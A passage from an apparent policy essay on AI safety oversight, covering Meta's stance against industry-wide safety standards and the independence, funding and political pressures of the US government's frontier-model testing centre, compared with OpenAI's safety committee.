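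Meta has not joined the plan. Mark Zuckerberg rejects industry-wide coordination on safety standards, and the company thinks each developer should be responsible for the safety of its own products. Jensen Huang, who runs Nvidia, also calls AI safety an engineering problem for companies to solve. This view has some merit, because a mistake in a shared standard can affect every company at once, and three leading companies could set rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow. But Zuckerberg's approach relies entirely on the internal controls that the three premises give reason to doubt. Meta did sign the White House accord, which leaves most of the responsibility with each company.

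### The independence of the government's own testers

Toner and McCauley warned that regulation could also go wrong. They wanted policymakers to "act independently of leading AI companies" and to watch for rules that protect the companies already ahead. A month earlier, the US Department of Homeland Security had announced a 22-member AI safety board that included Altman and the chief executives of Nvidia and Alphabet.

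The recent worry in Washington has been about political influence. The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), until recently the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tests frontier models for the Commerce Department. In June 2026 administration officials told it to stop publishing its assessments while they carried out a new executive order, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked CAISSI officials to report informally to a White House office (published in La Nación as *Staff at the US center for AI safety*). Some critics fear that CAISSI may alter or soften its findings to suit the technology industry.

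Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. It needs both, because it has no permanent director and a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* reports that a White House official cited poor coordination with the Commerce Department as the reason for moving three of the centre's senior staff to the White House. Security officials may also have good reasons to keep some test results secret.

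Still, the centre would do badly on several of the tests that critics apply to the SSC. It depends on people with a strong interest in the outcome, it has few resources, and it has stopped publishing. A former Anthropic researcher who was its director in April lost the job within days. Austin recounts that Trump had also threatened AI companies with "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" if they tried to slow development. A government tester who thought a model too dangerous to release might therefore find it harder to say so than a member of OpenAI's committee would.

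Congress could try to give the centre's director a fixed term and protection against dismissal, as the Federal Reserve's governors have. But Caputo notes that US courts have become less willing to accept such limits on the president's power, at least since *Seila Law v. CFPB* (2020), in which the Supreme Court struck down such protection for the director of a consumer agency. That ruling doesn't apply to private companies, so OpenAI could give the SSC's members this kind of protection without waiting for Congress or the courts.
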